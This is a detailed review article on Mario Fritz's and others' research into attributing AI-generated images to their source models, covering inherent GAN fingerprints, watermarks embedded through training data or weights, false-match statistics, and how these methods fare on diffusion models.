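# Mario Fritz on attributing and fingerprinting AI-generated images

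## Recognising which GAN made an image, 2018–2019

Attributing an AI-generated image means working out which model made it, a separate task from detecting whether an image is AI-generated. Mario Fritz, a professor at Saarland University, works on the security and privacy of machine learning at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. From 2018 he developed attribution methods with Larry Davis, a computer vision researcher at the University of Maryland, and Ning Yu, then a doctoral student whom he and Davis jointly supervised.

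In *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018) wanted to help investigators trace malicious fakes and to help companies protect image generators they had built with a great deal of data, computing, and trial and error.

The images came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading technique for realistic synthetic images. A GAN is a pair of neural networks trained together. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator tries to tell generated images from real photographs. Training adjusts the discriminator to catch more fakes and the generator to get more of them past it. Once training ends, the generator's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) stay fixed, so every image it makes passes through the same series of filters. If those filters leave a trace, it should appear in every image.

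### From camera noise to GAN noise

The idea of looking for such a trace came from camera forensics. Small manufacturing imperfections, which differ from one camera sensor to the next, make some pixels respond slightly more strongly to light than others. This leaves a faint, stable pattern in every photograph the camera takes, known as photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU). An examiner who has estimated a camera's pattern can check whether a photograph carries it.

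A GAN has no sensor, but in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018) applied the method for fingerprinting cameras to GAN images. They estimated the visible content of each image X with a denoising filter f and subtracted it to get a noise residual, R = X − f(X). They assumed that each residual is the sum of a fixed fingerprint F, shared by all images from one GAN, and random noise that varies between images. Averaging many residuals cancels the noise and leaves F. With two or eight images, the average was mostly leftover picture content, but with 512 it showed a faint, almost periodic texture. To attribute a new image, they compared its residual with the stored fingerprint of every candidate GAN and picked the closest.

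Marra and colleagues tested 20 sets of images from three types of GAN, alongside photographs from two Nikon cameras, and attributed 90.3% of images correctly. The main exceptions were two sets from a single generator with shared weights. They also noticed a weaker resemblance between the fingerprints of different GANs of the same type. They closed by asking how much of a fingerprint comes from a network's architecture (the number and type of its layers) and how much from its weights.

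Yu, Davis and Fritz worked on the same problem at the same time. Their first draft appeared in November 2018, a month before the paper by Marra and colleagues, which cites it. Yu and colleagues' published version, presented at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) in 2019, uses the PRNU method as its main baseline and answers much of the question about weights.

### How the 2019 classifier works

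Marra and colleagues defined a fingerprint in advance as the average of the residuals left by a denoising filter. Yu and colleagues instead trained a neural network to find the useful traces.

Each training example is a pair (I, y), where I is an image and y is the label of its source. The possible sources are a fixed list of several GANs plus "real". A convolutional network, the standard kind for recognising images, converts each image into a vector of 512 numbers. The final layer holds a vector of 512 weights for each source. The network multiplies the image's vector by each source's vector entry by entry, adds up the products to get that source's score, and attributes the image to the source with the highest score. Training adjusts the whole network, including the final layer, to raise the correct source's score.

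Yu and colleagues call the image's 512 numbers the *image fingerprint* and the 512 final-layer weights for a source its *model fingerprint*. Both are inherent fingerprints, meaning that nobody added the underlying trace on purpose. A model fingerprint in this sense exists only inside a particular classifier trained to separate a particular list of sources, so one could not extract it from a GAN alone. Other researchers use "fingerprint" differently. Vonderfecht and Liu (2024), in *Fingerprints of Super Resolution Networks*, noted that the field had no agreed definition, and Song, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2024), in *ManiFPT*, proposed a formal one for the same reason.

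A single classifier trained on images from all the sources represents them in one common space. Each GAN already has a discriminator trained to detect fakes, but different discriminators represent images in different ways, so their representations can't be compared directly. The classifier also needs no access to a GAN's internals. To cover a commercial service, an investigator can request a large batch of its images, label them with the service's name and add them to the training data. An investigator can also use the classifier to test a service's claim that it runs a certain model, by checking whether most of its images get the expected label.

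A vector of 512 numbers is hard to interpret, so Yu and colleagues also built a variant that shows fingerprints as pictures. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, produces a copy R(I) of each input I. The difference R(I) − I is the image fingerprint. Each source also has a model fingerprint, a picture of the same size whose pixel values are learned in training. A source's score is the correlation between the two fingerprints, calculated by subtracting the mean from each, scaling both to unit length, and taking their inner product. Training balances the copy's pixel-by-pixel closeness to the input, its realism, and correct attribution. This version is harder to train and slightly less accurate, so Yu and colleagues recommend it only for inspection.

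### Accuracy, and how little has to differ

The experiments used two collections of photographs, CelebA (celebrity faces) and LSUN (bedrooms). Yu and colleagues trained every GAN from scratch to produce 128×128-pixel images. They then used 100,000 images from each source to train the classifier and another 10,000 to test it.

They varied one thing at a time. They first varied the type of GAN, using four leading designs of the day (ProGAN, SNGAN, CramerGAN and MMDGAN) as well as real photographs. Then they used only ProGAN and varied its training images. They started with a base set of 100,000 photographs, made ten other sets that differed from it by as little as one photograph or as much as all of them, and trained a separate ProGAN on each. Finally, they trained ten ProGANs on identical data, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights.

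| What differed between the GANs | Faces: classifier | Faces: PRNU | Bedrooms: classifier | Bedrooms: PRNU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of GAN | 99.43% | 86.61% | 98.58% | 67.84% |
| Training images | 99.50% | 92.28% | 97.66% | 70.55% |
| Random seed | 99.14% | 89.40% | 97.04% | 69.73% |

The classifier beat PRNU in every test, by a wide margin on bedroom images. Its accuracy hardly changed across the tests in the table. It distinguished ten copies of the same GAN, trained on the same photographs, about as easily as four different GAN designs. The amount of overlap between training sets made no difference either, and the classifier could tell GANs apart even when their training sets differed by a single photograph.

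Yu and colleagues attribute this to how GANs train. The generator and the discriminator train against each other and need not reach one particular solution. Changing one image changes one training step, which changes every later step and leads to different final weights. The two GANs may make equally good images, but in slightly different ways. On this account, the training-set result and the seed result have the same cause.

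When Yu and colleagues trained two ProGANs on the same data with the same seed, the classifier did no better than guessing at telling them apart. This sanity check supports the explanation and makes it unlikely that the high scores elsewhere came from an accident of how the images were stored or labelled.

The trace is mostly in the image's fine detail, though not only there. On faces in the seed test, the classifier still reached 95.50% accuracy on images that Yu and colleagues had blurred and shrunk to 32×32 pixels, and 67.44% at 8×8. When they kept only the finest detail available at each of those sizes, accuracy rose to 98.52% and 78.74%. The trace is also spread across the image, so the classifier could work from small patches. Patches of 24×24 pixels were enough for faces (99.24%), while bedrooms needed patches of about 52×52 (95.94%).

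### What ordinary edits do to the trace

A trace in fine detail is easy to damage. Yu and colleagues repeated the seed test, which had eleven possible answers (ten ProGANs and "real"), with test images altered in five ways: random noise, blur, cropping by 5–20%, JPEG compression at quality settings between 10 and 75, and artificial relighting. In a sixth test, each of these edits had a 50% chance of being applied. They then retrained the classifier on edited images and tested it again.

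| Edit | Faces: before retraining | Faces: after | Bedrooms: before retraining | Bedrooms: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 9.14% | 93.02% | 11.80% | 95.30% |
| Blur | 49.64% | 97.20% | 74.48% | 96.68% |
| Cropping | 46.80% | 98.28% | 86.20% | 97.30% |
| JPEG compression | 8.77% | 88.02% | 24.73% | 92.40% |
| Relighting | 94.02% | 98.66% | 62.21% | 97.36% |
| Random combination | 19.31% | 72.64% | 24.44% | 83.42% |

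Noise and JPEG compression reduced the classifier's accuracy on faces to the level of guessing, about 9% with eleven possible answers. Before retraining, the older PRNU method handled noise better, scoring 57.88% on faces, but it gained little from retraining and finished well behind. The JPEG result matters most in practice because images get compressed as they are shared online. Marra and colleagues had reported almost no loss from JPEG, but they tested only very mild compression, at quality 95.

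Retraining brought most of the accuracy back, which shows that the edits had mostly hidden the trace from the original classifier rather than erased it. However, Yu and colleagues assumed that the defender knows which type of edit to expect. The random combination of edits is a more realistic test for images of unknown history, though even there the retrained classifier had already seen the same types of edit. They describe the recovery on combined edits as minimal, which seems harsh for a rise from 19% to 73%, but more than one wrong answer in four is a lot for something meant to serve as evidence. None of these edits targeted the fingerprint specifically, whereas later tests used attacks that did.

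### A fingerprint of a training run

Suppose the seed result is right. Then what the classifier recognises is one training run. It does not recognise "ProGAN" as such, still less the company that trained it. In the terms of camera forensics, this is like matching a photograph to an individual camera. *Deepfake Media Forensics* (2024), a survey, makes *Deepfake Media Forensics* (2024)

 the comparison one level up, likening classifiers that recognise an architecture to the identification of camera models.

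The classifier's list of sources is fixed, so it gives an image from any other GAN one of the existing labels. This is a serious problem in practice because, as Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deepfake Network Architecture Attribution*, a malicious user would probably download a project's code and then train or adjust the model privately. That produces a new fingerprint, and nobody else has labelled images from which to learn it. Adding a new model requires collecting its images and retraining the classifier. *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (2025) still described existing methods as confined to known generators.

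In 2021 Ding, Thakur and Li disputed the seed result in *Does a GAN leave distinct model-specific fingerprints?*, concluding that fingerprints are independent of the seed. They trained a model on images from two seeds each of ProGAN and SNGAN, then tested it on seven new seeds of each. The fingerprints of the new ProGANs correlated at 0.61 to 0.91 with those of the known ProGANs, but at only about 0.3 with those of the SNGANs.

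The two findings are probably compatible. Ding and colleagues trained their model to group images from the same type of GAN, which rewards it for ignoring the seed. Yu and colleagues trained theirs to separate seeds. An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that GAN images carry traces of both architecture and seed. They cut images into a 4×4 grid, trained classifiers on patches from one position, and tested them on all sixteen. A classifier for architectures stayed above 90% at every position, but a classifier for seeds did well only at the position it had trained on and dropped sharply elsewhere. So architecture seems to leave a uniform trace across the image, while the weights leave one that varies with position.

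Independent work also supports run-specific traces. Vonderfecht and Liu studied 205 networks that enlarge small images and found that those trained with a GAN-style discriminator had fingerprints highly sensitive to the seed. Networks with less freedom in what they could output were harder to tell apart. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) also found differences between seeds in diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step, but it used a different kind of fingerprint.

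### Is the classifier looking at the picture?

A classifier will use any feature that helps it get the right answer, so if one GAN tends to draw eyes in a certain way, the classifier can learn the eyes and ignore subtler traces. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2021) raised this objection in *Learning to Disentangle GAN Fingerprint for Fake Image Attribution* and tested it on the 2019 classifier. They trained the classifier to recognise real photographs and four types of GAN trained on faces. It scored 99.44% on new images from the same models, but only 65.18% on images from the same four types trained on bedrooms. Their own method, designed to suppress image content, did better but also fell, from 99.99% to 78.72%.

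This drop alone does not prove the objection, because a GAN trained on bedrooms has different weights as well as different subject matter, and the seed result already implies that new weights bring a new fingerprint. The 2022 paper by Yang and colleagues helps to separate the two causes. In its tests, the 2019 classifier scored 98.88% on the face models it knew and 83.50% on ProGANs that differed only in seed, but 38.54% when the training data changed and 35.21% when the known models had received extra training on other images. The comparison is rough because the seed test covered only ProGAN, but changing the content lowered the score far more than changing the seed. Maps of the image regions the classifier focused on also highlighted eyes and mouths.

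Yu and colleagues' fingerprint images support the same conclusion. They report that the fingerprint for real photographs concentrates on the eyes, while those for GAN images also draw on the background, which is harder for GANs to imitate.

Fritz and his co-authors were concerned that the classifier might be relying on obvious flaws, so they repeated the seed test on only the 10% of test images that most resembled real photographs, according to a measure of perceptual similarity. Without retraining, the classifier scored 99.93% on faces and 98.16% on bedrooms. These results show that it does not rely only on obvious flaws. They are weaker evidence that it ignores image content, such as eyes and backgrounds, which even flawless images of faces contain.

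The seed test is better evidence here. All ten ProGANs had learned from the same faces, so the classifier could not rely on gross differences in subject matter. Yu and colleagues also measured the distance between sources relative to the spread within each source. The ratio was only 1.10 with features from a standard image-recognition network, which barely separated the ten GANs, but 80.28 with the classifier's own features. The classifier had therefore found something that ordinary image recognition mostly misses. This may still be tied to content in a subtler way. Yang and colleagues suspect that the seed traces in their grid experiment changed with position because different parts of a face sit in different places.

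Image content still complicates attribution. *Representation and Reference Selection in Training-Free Synthetic Image Attribution* (2026) compares a query image with reference images from each candidate generator. It warns that a difference in what the images depict can be mistaken for a difference in source, so it chooses references with similar content.

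## Building a fingerprint into the generator, 2020–2022

Fritz and Yu changed their approach because the 2019 classifier depends on traces that generators leave by accident, and future generators may not leave them. As generators improve, their images match real ones more closely and contain fewer traces. Developers can also remove a known trace on purpose. For example, after researchers found that GAN images contain the wrong mix of coarse and fine detail, others added a correction to GAN training, and detectors that relied on the mismatch became much less accurate. The argument extends to any successful detector, since developers can use it in place of the discriminator to train a generator that evades it.

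This argument is mainly about detection, but in the limit it applies to attribution too. Two generators that both reproduced real photographs perfectly would match each other, so no classifier could tell their images apart.

The 2019 method was passive and looked for traces already in an image. In the new, proactive methods, the developer adds an artificial fingerprint before releasing the model. This fingerprint is a string of bits that a decoder can read from every image the generator makes.

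### Marking the training images

Yu, Vladislav Skripniuk, Sahar Abdelnabi and Fritz introduced the first version in *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models* (2020), which they presented at ICCV in 2021. Skripniuk and Abdelnabi were both at CISPA. The method changes the generator's training images but not its code.

The first stage uses steganography, the hiding of a message in an image so that people do not notice it. Yu and colleagues train two networks together. The encoder E takes an image x and a random string w of 100 bits, and returns a nearly identical image that contains the string. The decoder D tries to read the string back. Training minimises

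error in the decoded bits + λ · ‖E(x, w) − x‖²

where the second term penalises visible changes and λ sets its weight. They start with λ at zero, because otherwise the encoder never learns to hide the string accurately. Once the decoder reads 95% of bits correctly, they gradually raise λ to 10. For 128×128-pixel images this stage takes about two hours on one graphics processor.

In the second stage, the developer picks one string and hides it in every training image. In the third, the developer trains the generator as usual, but on the marked images. In the fourth, the developer runs the decoder on the generator's output.

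Training pushes the generator to reproduce the hidden pattern along with everything else the training images share, even though the generator never receives the string and its training objective doesn't include one. Every training image contains the pattern, so a generated image without it is easier for the discriminator to identify as fake.

Yu and colleagues tested five types of GAN. They measured bitwise accuracy, the share of bits decoded correctly, for which guessing gives 0.50. They measured image quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real images, for which lower is better. These are some of their results:

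| Training images | Generator | Bitwise accuracy | FID without fingerprint | FID with fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | ProGAN | 0.98 | 14.09 | 14.38 |
| Faces | StyleGAN2 | 0.99 | 6.41 | 6.23 |
| Bedrooms | ProGAN | 0.93 | 29.16 | 32.58 |
| Bedrooms | StyleGAN2 | 0.99 | 13.92 | 14.71 |
| Cats | ProGAN | 0.98 | 45.22 | 48.97 |
| Cats | StyleGAN2 | 0.99 | 31.01 | 32.60 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | BigGAN | 0.99 | 6.25 | 6.80 |
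| Zebras, made from horses | CUT | 0.99 | 22.98 | 23.43 |

Only ProGAN on bedrooms scored below 0.98, and the largest loss of quality was 3.75 FID points, for ProGAN on cats. The newer StyleGAN2 carried the fingerprint at least as well as ProGAN, which is encouraging for a method meant to keep working as generators improve. Similar transfer has since appeared outside GANs. For example, the watermarks in *BitMark* (2025) remained detectable in the output of a second image model fine-tuned on marked images.

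When Yu and colleagues marked the faces with two conventional steganography tools, bitwise accuracy on StyleGAN2's output was 0.51 and 0.53, about the level of guessing. They suggest that a deep discriminator detects patterns produced by another deep network but not those produced by hand-designed processing. They did not test this explanation separately, and there may be a simpler one. Both tools alter the numbers in which a JPEG file stores an image, and a generator that only approximates its training images has little chance of reproducing such small changes exactly.

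Yu and colleagues also tried a more direct method, training ProGAN on clean faces while rewarding it for producing images from which the string could be decoded. Bitwise accuracy reached 0.93, but FID rose from 14.09 to 60.28 because the goal of making realistic images interfered with the goal of making the string decodable. Marking the training data avoids this conflict.

### Edits and secrecy

The fingerprint tolerates moderate editing. Yu and colleagues counted it as working while bitwise accuracy stayed at 75% or more. For ProGAN faces, that allowed blurring with a kernel of up to 5 pixels, JPEG compression down to quality 50, and cropping to the central 86×86 pixels, or 45% of the image. For bedrooms, the supplement reports that the fingerprint tolerated blur up to 7 pixels and JPEG quality down to 30, but cropping only to 108×108 pixels. Unlike the 2019 classifier, the decoder needed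 no retraining on edited images to tolerate these edits.

Beyond these ranges, the decoder also failed on marked training photographs that had received the same edits. Heavy edits therefore defeat the steganography itself, and passing the fingerprint through the generator adds little further damage. Altering the generator was less effective at removing the fingerprint than altering its images. When Yu and colleagues added random noise to the generator's weights or rounded them coarsely, image quality collapsed before the fingerprint did. None of these image edits or weight changes was designed to remove a fingerprint.

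They then tested whether an outsider could tell that a generator carries a fingerprint. The attacker has an unlabeled mix of marked and unmarked generated images, and creates labels by adding more marks. Running the images through a steganography encoder twice gives copies with two or three marks, while the originals have none or one. The attacker trains a classifier to separate these two groups, adds one mark to each image under test, and uses the classifier to predict which group it now belongs to. On 250 marked and 250 unmarked images, this attack was right 50.3% of the time. It did no better when the attacker had the developer's own encoder and decoder, and reached only 50.4% when the attacker also had a string that differed from the true one by only 10 bits.

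The last two results are weaker than they sound, because anyone with the decoder can skip the classifier, decode several images from the same generator and check whether nearly the same string keeps coming out. The test shows that one statistical attack fails, but secrecy still depends on the developer keeping the decoder private, as Yu and colleagues assume. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *PTW*, confirmed with existing attacks that this kind of fingerprint is hard to detect from a generator's images alone.

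### How many bits have to match

Decoding is rarely perfect, so the developer needs a rule for how close is close enough. Yu and colleagues treat an unmarked image as a series of coin flips: each decoded bit has a 50% chance of agreeing with the corresponding bit of a given fingerprint. For a string of n bits, the probability that at least k agree by luck is

P(X ≥ k) = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) · 0.5ⁿ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. With 100 bits, an unmarked image matches 50 on average. A conventional significance level of 5% would require only 59 matches, and about one unmarked image in 23 would pass. Yu and colleagues require 75, which happens by luck with probability 2.8×10⁻⁷, or less than once in three million.

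That figure is for a single fingerprint. A developer who has released many copies must compare each image with all of their fingerprints, and every comparison is another chance of a false match. With a million fingerprints on the register, the expected number of false matches per unmarked image is 1,000,000 × 2.8×10⁻⁷ = 0.28. Roughly one unmarked image in four would match at least one copy. Fortunately the probability falls very quickly as the threshold rises:

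| Matching bits required, out of 100 | Chance of matching one fingerprint | Expected false matches among a million |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2.8×10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| 80 | 5.6×10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00056 |
| 85 | 2.4×10⁻¹³ | 0.00000024 |

A threshold of 85% would make little difference for unedited images, where most generators reach 98% or 99%. But it would shrink the working ranges for edited images, which Yu and colleagues calculated using a threshold of 75%.

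Later researchers included this correction. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, used 48-bit strings and allowed one false match per million unmarked images. They required 41 matching bits for a single model and 44 for a thousand. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content*, tested registers of up to a million users with 64-bit strings, requiring at least 90% of the bits to match. They identified the right user almost every time, with hardly any false matches. They also recommend making each new user's string as different as possible from those already issued, since similar strings leave less room for decoding errors.

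The coin-flip assumption is only roughly true. Fernandez and colleagues found that their decoder's bits on unmarked images were strongly biased and correlated, and had to add a correction. In *WARP* (2026), Abud, Yakushev and colleagues ran a different 100-bit decoder on 100,000 unmarked photographs. The bits failed a statistical test for fair, independent flips, but the assumption still predicted detection rates close to the measured ones. This supports using the assumption for false-match rates around one in a thousand, but 100,000 photographs are far too few to check a probability like 2.8×10⁻⁷.

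Choosing fingerprints at random gives some protection against a biased decoder. If the developer sets each bit of a fingerprint by a fair coin flip, that bit matches the decoded bit half the time, whatever the decoder tends to produce. The expected number of false matches, averaged over possible registers, therefore stays at 0.28. But bias concentrates those matches on the fingerprints that resemble the decoder's usual output, so the same few users could be falsely accused repeatedly.

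### What the perfect score means

Yu and colleagues compared the fingerprints with two passive detectors in an open-world test, where some sources are new to the detector. Each setting used 4,000 real images and 4,000 images from four generators with different fingerprints. The 2019 classifier, trained on four other generators, scored 49–51% at telling real from fake, no better than guessing. A detector that Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues had released in 2020, designed to work on unfamiliar generators, scored 82–96%. Checking fingerprints scored 100% in every setting, both at telling real from fake and at identifying the right generator. The 2019 classifier scored 17–60% at identifying the generator.

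Yu and colleagues had fingerprinted every generator that produced the fakes in the test and had all the fingerprints on file, so the perfect score confirms that the decoder reads them reliably. The coin-flip calculation gives about 0.004 expected false matches for four registered fingerprints and 4,000 real images, so the absence of false alarms was also expected.

The passive detectors had a harder job, because they had to judge images from generators whose makers had given them no help. The new method would have counted an image from a generator without a fingerprint as real. "Open-world" is fair in that a developer can add new models without retraining the decoder, but it doesn't extend to models from developers who don't take part. Yu and colleagues say they rely on responsible developers being willing to add fingerprints. The test supports the narrower conclusion that, for a developer's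 own models, a deliberate fingerprint is much more dependable than an accidental one.

### A new copy in five seconds

Marking the training data is slow because each new fingerprint needs a newly marked dataset and a new training run, which takes three to five days. A developer could give each model its own fingerprint this way, but could hardly make a separate one for each of a thousand users.

Yu, Skripniuk, Chen, Davis and Fritz presented *Responsible Disclosure of Generative Models Using Scalable Fingerprinting* at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2022. They train one generator to work with many different fingerprints, then produce individual copies from it in about five seconds each.

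The starting point is StyleGAN2, whose layers consist mainly of convolution filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image. A further network turns a 128-bit string into a set of scaling factors, and each factor multiplies part of a filter:

new weights = factor computed from the string × original weights

To make a copy for a user, the developer chooses a string, does the multiplication once and hands over the resulting weights. The user gets what looks like an ordinary generator, with no separate watermarking step to delete and no string input to change.

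This returns to the direct route that had ruined image quality in the earlier experiment, but with a better-designed objective. Training combines four loss terms:

- The adversarial loss is the usual contest with the discriminator, and keeps the images realistic.
- The latent reconstruction loss requires a network to recover the generator's random input from the finished image. This keeps the images varied, because the input would be unrecoverable if the generator made similar pictures from different inputs.
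- The fingerprint reconstruction loss requires the same network to recover the 128 bits.
- The consistency loss compares images made from the same random input with different fingerprints, and penalises differences between them. It keeps the fingerprint from changing what the picture shows.

Bitwise accuracy was between 0.991 and 0.996 on faces, bedrooms and cats, and FID worsened by at most 2.93. These scores are for fingerprints that were not used in training, and a developer needs this generalisation to issue new ones later. Yu and colleagues found that training had to include about 10,000 different fingerprints before the decoder could read new ones reliably. With fewer, it learned those particular fingerprints instead of how to read bits.

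### Capacity and robustness claims

Yu and colleagues state that 128 bits allow "in principle" more than 10³⁸ identifiable models. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4×10³⁸, strings of that length. But they count a fingerprint as a match when at least 121 of the 128 bits agree, and about 10¹¹ strings lie within seven bits of any given string. If a developer issued all 2¹²⁸ strings as fingerprints, every image, marked or not, would match about 10¹¹ of them.

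The rule can single out one copy only if every two fingerprints differ in at least 15 bits. Otherwise, a decoded string could fall within seven bits of both. At most about 3×10²⁷ strings can meet this requirement. A developer who drew fingerprints at random could expect the first pair that is too close after roughly 19 billion copies. That is still more than anyone needs, so the objection is to the number of fingerprints, not the method. Yu and colleagues' own simulation of how much strings overlap used a million strings, a more realistic scale.

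A more practical problem is that the robustness claim uses a lower threshold than the matching rule. As in the earlier work, Yu and colleagues report the range of blur, compression and other edits over which bitwise accuracy stays above 75%, or 96 bits of a 128-bit string. Their matching rule requires 121 correct bits, or about 95%. An image near the edge of the reported range would therefore fail to match, so the whole system must work over narrower ranges.

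Lowering the threshold to 96 would fix that but bring back false matches. An unmarked image reaches 96 with probability 6.4×10⁻⁹ for one fingerprint, so with a million copies on the register, about one unmarked image in 160 would match something. A threshold of 104 bits, or 81%, looks like a better compromise. With a million fingerprints, each unmarked image would produce about 2×10⁻⁷ false matches on average, and the decoder could get 24 bits wrong instead of seven. The 121-bit rule is much stricter than a register of that size requires, and it sacrifices robustness to support more fingerprints than any developer would use.

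The five-second figure also leaves out the first training run. Lukas and Kerschbaum point out that both methods require training a generator from scratch, which they estimate takes more than a month on a single graphics processor for a high-quality model. A developer with a finished generator would have to start again to add a fingerprint with either method.

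## Diffusion models and tests under attack, 2021–2026

Outside attribution, Fritz and Yu worked with others on detecting and preventing image manipulation. In *Beyond the Spectrum* (2021), He, Yu and colleagues expected that detectors relying on mismatches between coarse and fine detail in GAN images would fail as generators improved. Their detector instead re-synthesises an image, using networks that enlarge, denoise or colourise pictures, and checks the result for signs of forgery. *UnGANable*, which Fritz and others presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2023, protects photographs of faces from manipulation by GANs.

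Diffusion models have displaced GANs in most uses. Fritz and his co-authors developed both kinds of fingerprint on GANs and mostly tested them against ordinary edits rather than deliberate removal. Other researchers have since tested both kinds on diffusion models and against attackers.

### Marked training data

In the 2021 method, the discriminator pushed the GAN to copy the hidden pattern in its training images. A diffusion model has no discriminator and instead learns to recover photographs after random noise has been added to them, so it wasn't obvious that it would copy the pattern too.

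Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models*, showed that the 2021 fingerprinting procedure also works for diffusion models. They followed it closely, training the models from scratch on marked images. With 64-bit strings, they read 99.9% of the bits correctly on all four image collections, at least as good as the GAN results. Bitwise accuracy stayed at 98.7% or higher after further training on 100,000 unmarked images.

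The cost in image quality was larger than in 2021. These are the results for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel photographs:

| Length of string | Bitwise accuracy | FID of generated images | FID of marked training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No string | – | 1.97 | 0 |
| 4 bits | 99.9% | 2.42 | 0.51 |
| 16 bits | 99.9% | 3.60 | 1.65 |
| 64 bits | 99.9% | 6.84 | 4.34 |
| 128 bits | 90.3% | 7.97 | 5.36 |

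The last column compares the training images before and after marking. A model that copied its 64-bit training images perfectly would still score 4.34, so much of the damage happens before training begins. In 2021, a GAN trained on the same collection had lost only 0.55 FID points with a 100-bit string. But each team trained its own encoders, and a heavier mark reduces quality more in any generator, so the gap may have little to do with diffusion.

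Zhao and colleagues expect a mark to shift larger images less, because they have more room for a string. In their tests, a 64-bit mark shifted 64×64-pixel photographs of human faces less (2.77) than it shifted CIFAR-10 images, but it shifted photographs of animals at the same size slightly more (4.54).

All these models work directly on pixels. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-weight model that makes images from text, is a latent diffusion model. An autoencoder first compresses each training image into a smaller array of numbers, called a latent. The diffusion network learns to remove noise from latents, and the autoencoder's second half, the image decoder, turns a denoised latent into a picture.

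Zhao and colleagues considered Stable Diffusion too expensive to retrain on marked data, so they fine-tuned it to produce a chosen picture, such as a QR code, in response to a special prompt. An owner can use this to recognise their model if they can query it. But the method leaves ordinary images unmarked, so it cannot attribute an image found online.

### Why latent diffusion loses the mark

Meintz, Dubiński and two colleagues (2025), in *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, tested marked training data on both types of diffusion model. Three of the four work at CISPA. The team calls a watermark radioactive if it passes from one model's images into a second model trained on those images. They set each detector to flag 1% of unmarked images by mistake, so a detection rate of 1% means the watermark is gone.

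Meintz and colleagues detected the fingerprint in 82.5% of images from a pixel-space model trained on marked photographs. They then trained a second pixel-space model on 50,000 of the first model's images and detected the fingerprint in 82.2% of its output. This extends the 2021 result to a second generation of models. However, Zhao and colleagues reported that 99.9% of bits were correct. At that accuracy, nearly every image should pass such a lenient test, so the method seems to have worked less well in this replication.

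On Stable Diffusion 2.1 the same method failed at the first step, with a detection rate of 0.32%. Meintz and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on marked images because training it from scratch cost too much. The failure probably came from the model's autoencoder rather than from too little fine-tuning, since passing marked images through the autoencoder alone cut detection from 100% to 1%. The autoencoder discards fine detail, which is where Zhao and colleagues had concluded that the string mainly sits. The string is therefore missing from the latents used to train the diffusion network, and more training on them wouldn't help. An autoencoder trained on marked images from the start might behave differently, since its image decoder could learn from the marks.

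More robust watermarks did not solve the problem either. Three others survived the autoencoder, but detection still fell to 1% for a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on marked images. Repeating a single marked image for 800 rounds of training made no difference. Meintz and colleagues had more success with autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece from a fixed vocabulary of visual elements. They designed a watermark that favours certain elements and detected it in 29–38% of images from a second model of the same type, but it did not carry over to latent diffusion.

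The 2021 finding thus holds for diffusion models that work on pixels, but not for a standard latent model.

### Fine-tuning towards a fixed decoder

Stable Signature, a two-stage method by Fernandez and colleagues, avoids this problem by adding the fingerprint at the last step, when the image decoder turns the latent into a picture.

As in the 2021 method, they first train an encoder and a fingerprint decoder together, here with 48-bit strings and cropped or compressed images. They then discard the encoder and freeze the fingerprint decoder.

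Second, they pick a string and fine-tune the model's image decoder. They compress a photograph into a latent, rebuild it with the image decoder, and run the frozen fingerprint decoder on the result. Training adjusts only the image decoder, to minimise

error in the decoded bits + λ · visible difference from the original decoder's picture

with λ set to 2. This takes 100 updates on four images each, or about a minute on one graphics processor.

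When the training data is marked, the generator learns the pattern only by imitating the data. Stable Signature instead trains the generator directly to embed the string, as did the 2021 experiment that ruined ProGAN's image quality. But Stable Signature starts with an image decoder that already works, and a second loss term keeps the decoder's images close to the ones it made before. Fernandez and colleagues report no effect on FID. Unlike Yu and colleagues' methods, Stable Signature also works on a model that has already been trained.

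On unedited images, they detected 99% of the model's output at a calculated rate of one false alarm per billion ordinary images. Detection fell to 84% when only a tenth of the picture remained, and to 65% after a combination of cropping, brightening and JPEG compression. To test whether they could trace users, they fine-tuned 1,000 copies of the model and added unused strings to simulate a larger register. With 100,000 users and one expected false alarm per million images, they named the right user for 98% of unedited images and 40% of those with the combined edits, and never named a wrong user.

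The signature is specific to one model's image decoder and does not transfer to other models. It was one of the three watermarks that Meintz and colleagues could no longer detect after fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on watermarked images.

### Recognising a new generator from ten images

The 2019 classifier needed 100,000 images from every source to read inherent fingerprints, and it had to be retrained for each new source. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution as Retrieval*, treat attribution as a search problem. They keep a register with up to ten images from each generator, find the registered image most similar to the one in question, and assign its label.

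Wang and colleagues strip out most of the picture so that the comparison depends on traces rather than subject matter. A digital image stores each colour value as eight bits, and the last three bits record only tiny differences in shade. They set a colour value to full brightness if any of these three bits is 1, and to black otherwise. They train a network on real photographs processed this way, then briefly adapt it to the images in the register.

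GenImage, one of their two test collections, contains images from eight generators plus real photographs, so random guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time. With one registered image per generator, they attributed 40.4% of images correctly. Accuracy rose to 54.1% with five registered images per generator and was 54.0% with ten. Three comparison methods scored between 17% and 22% with ten.

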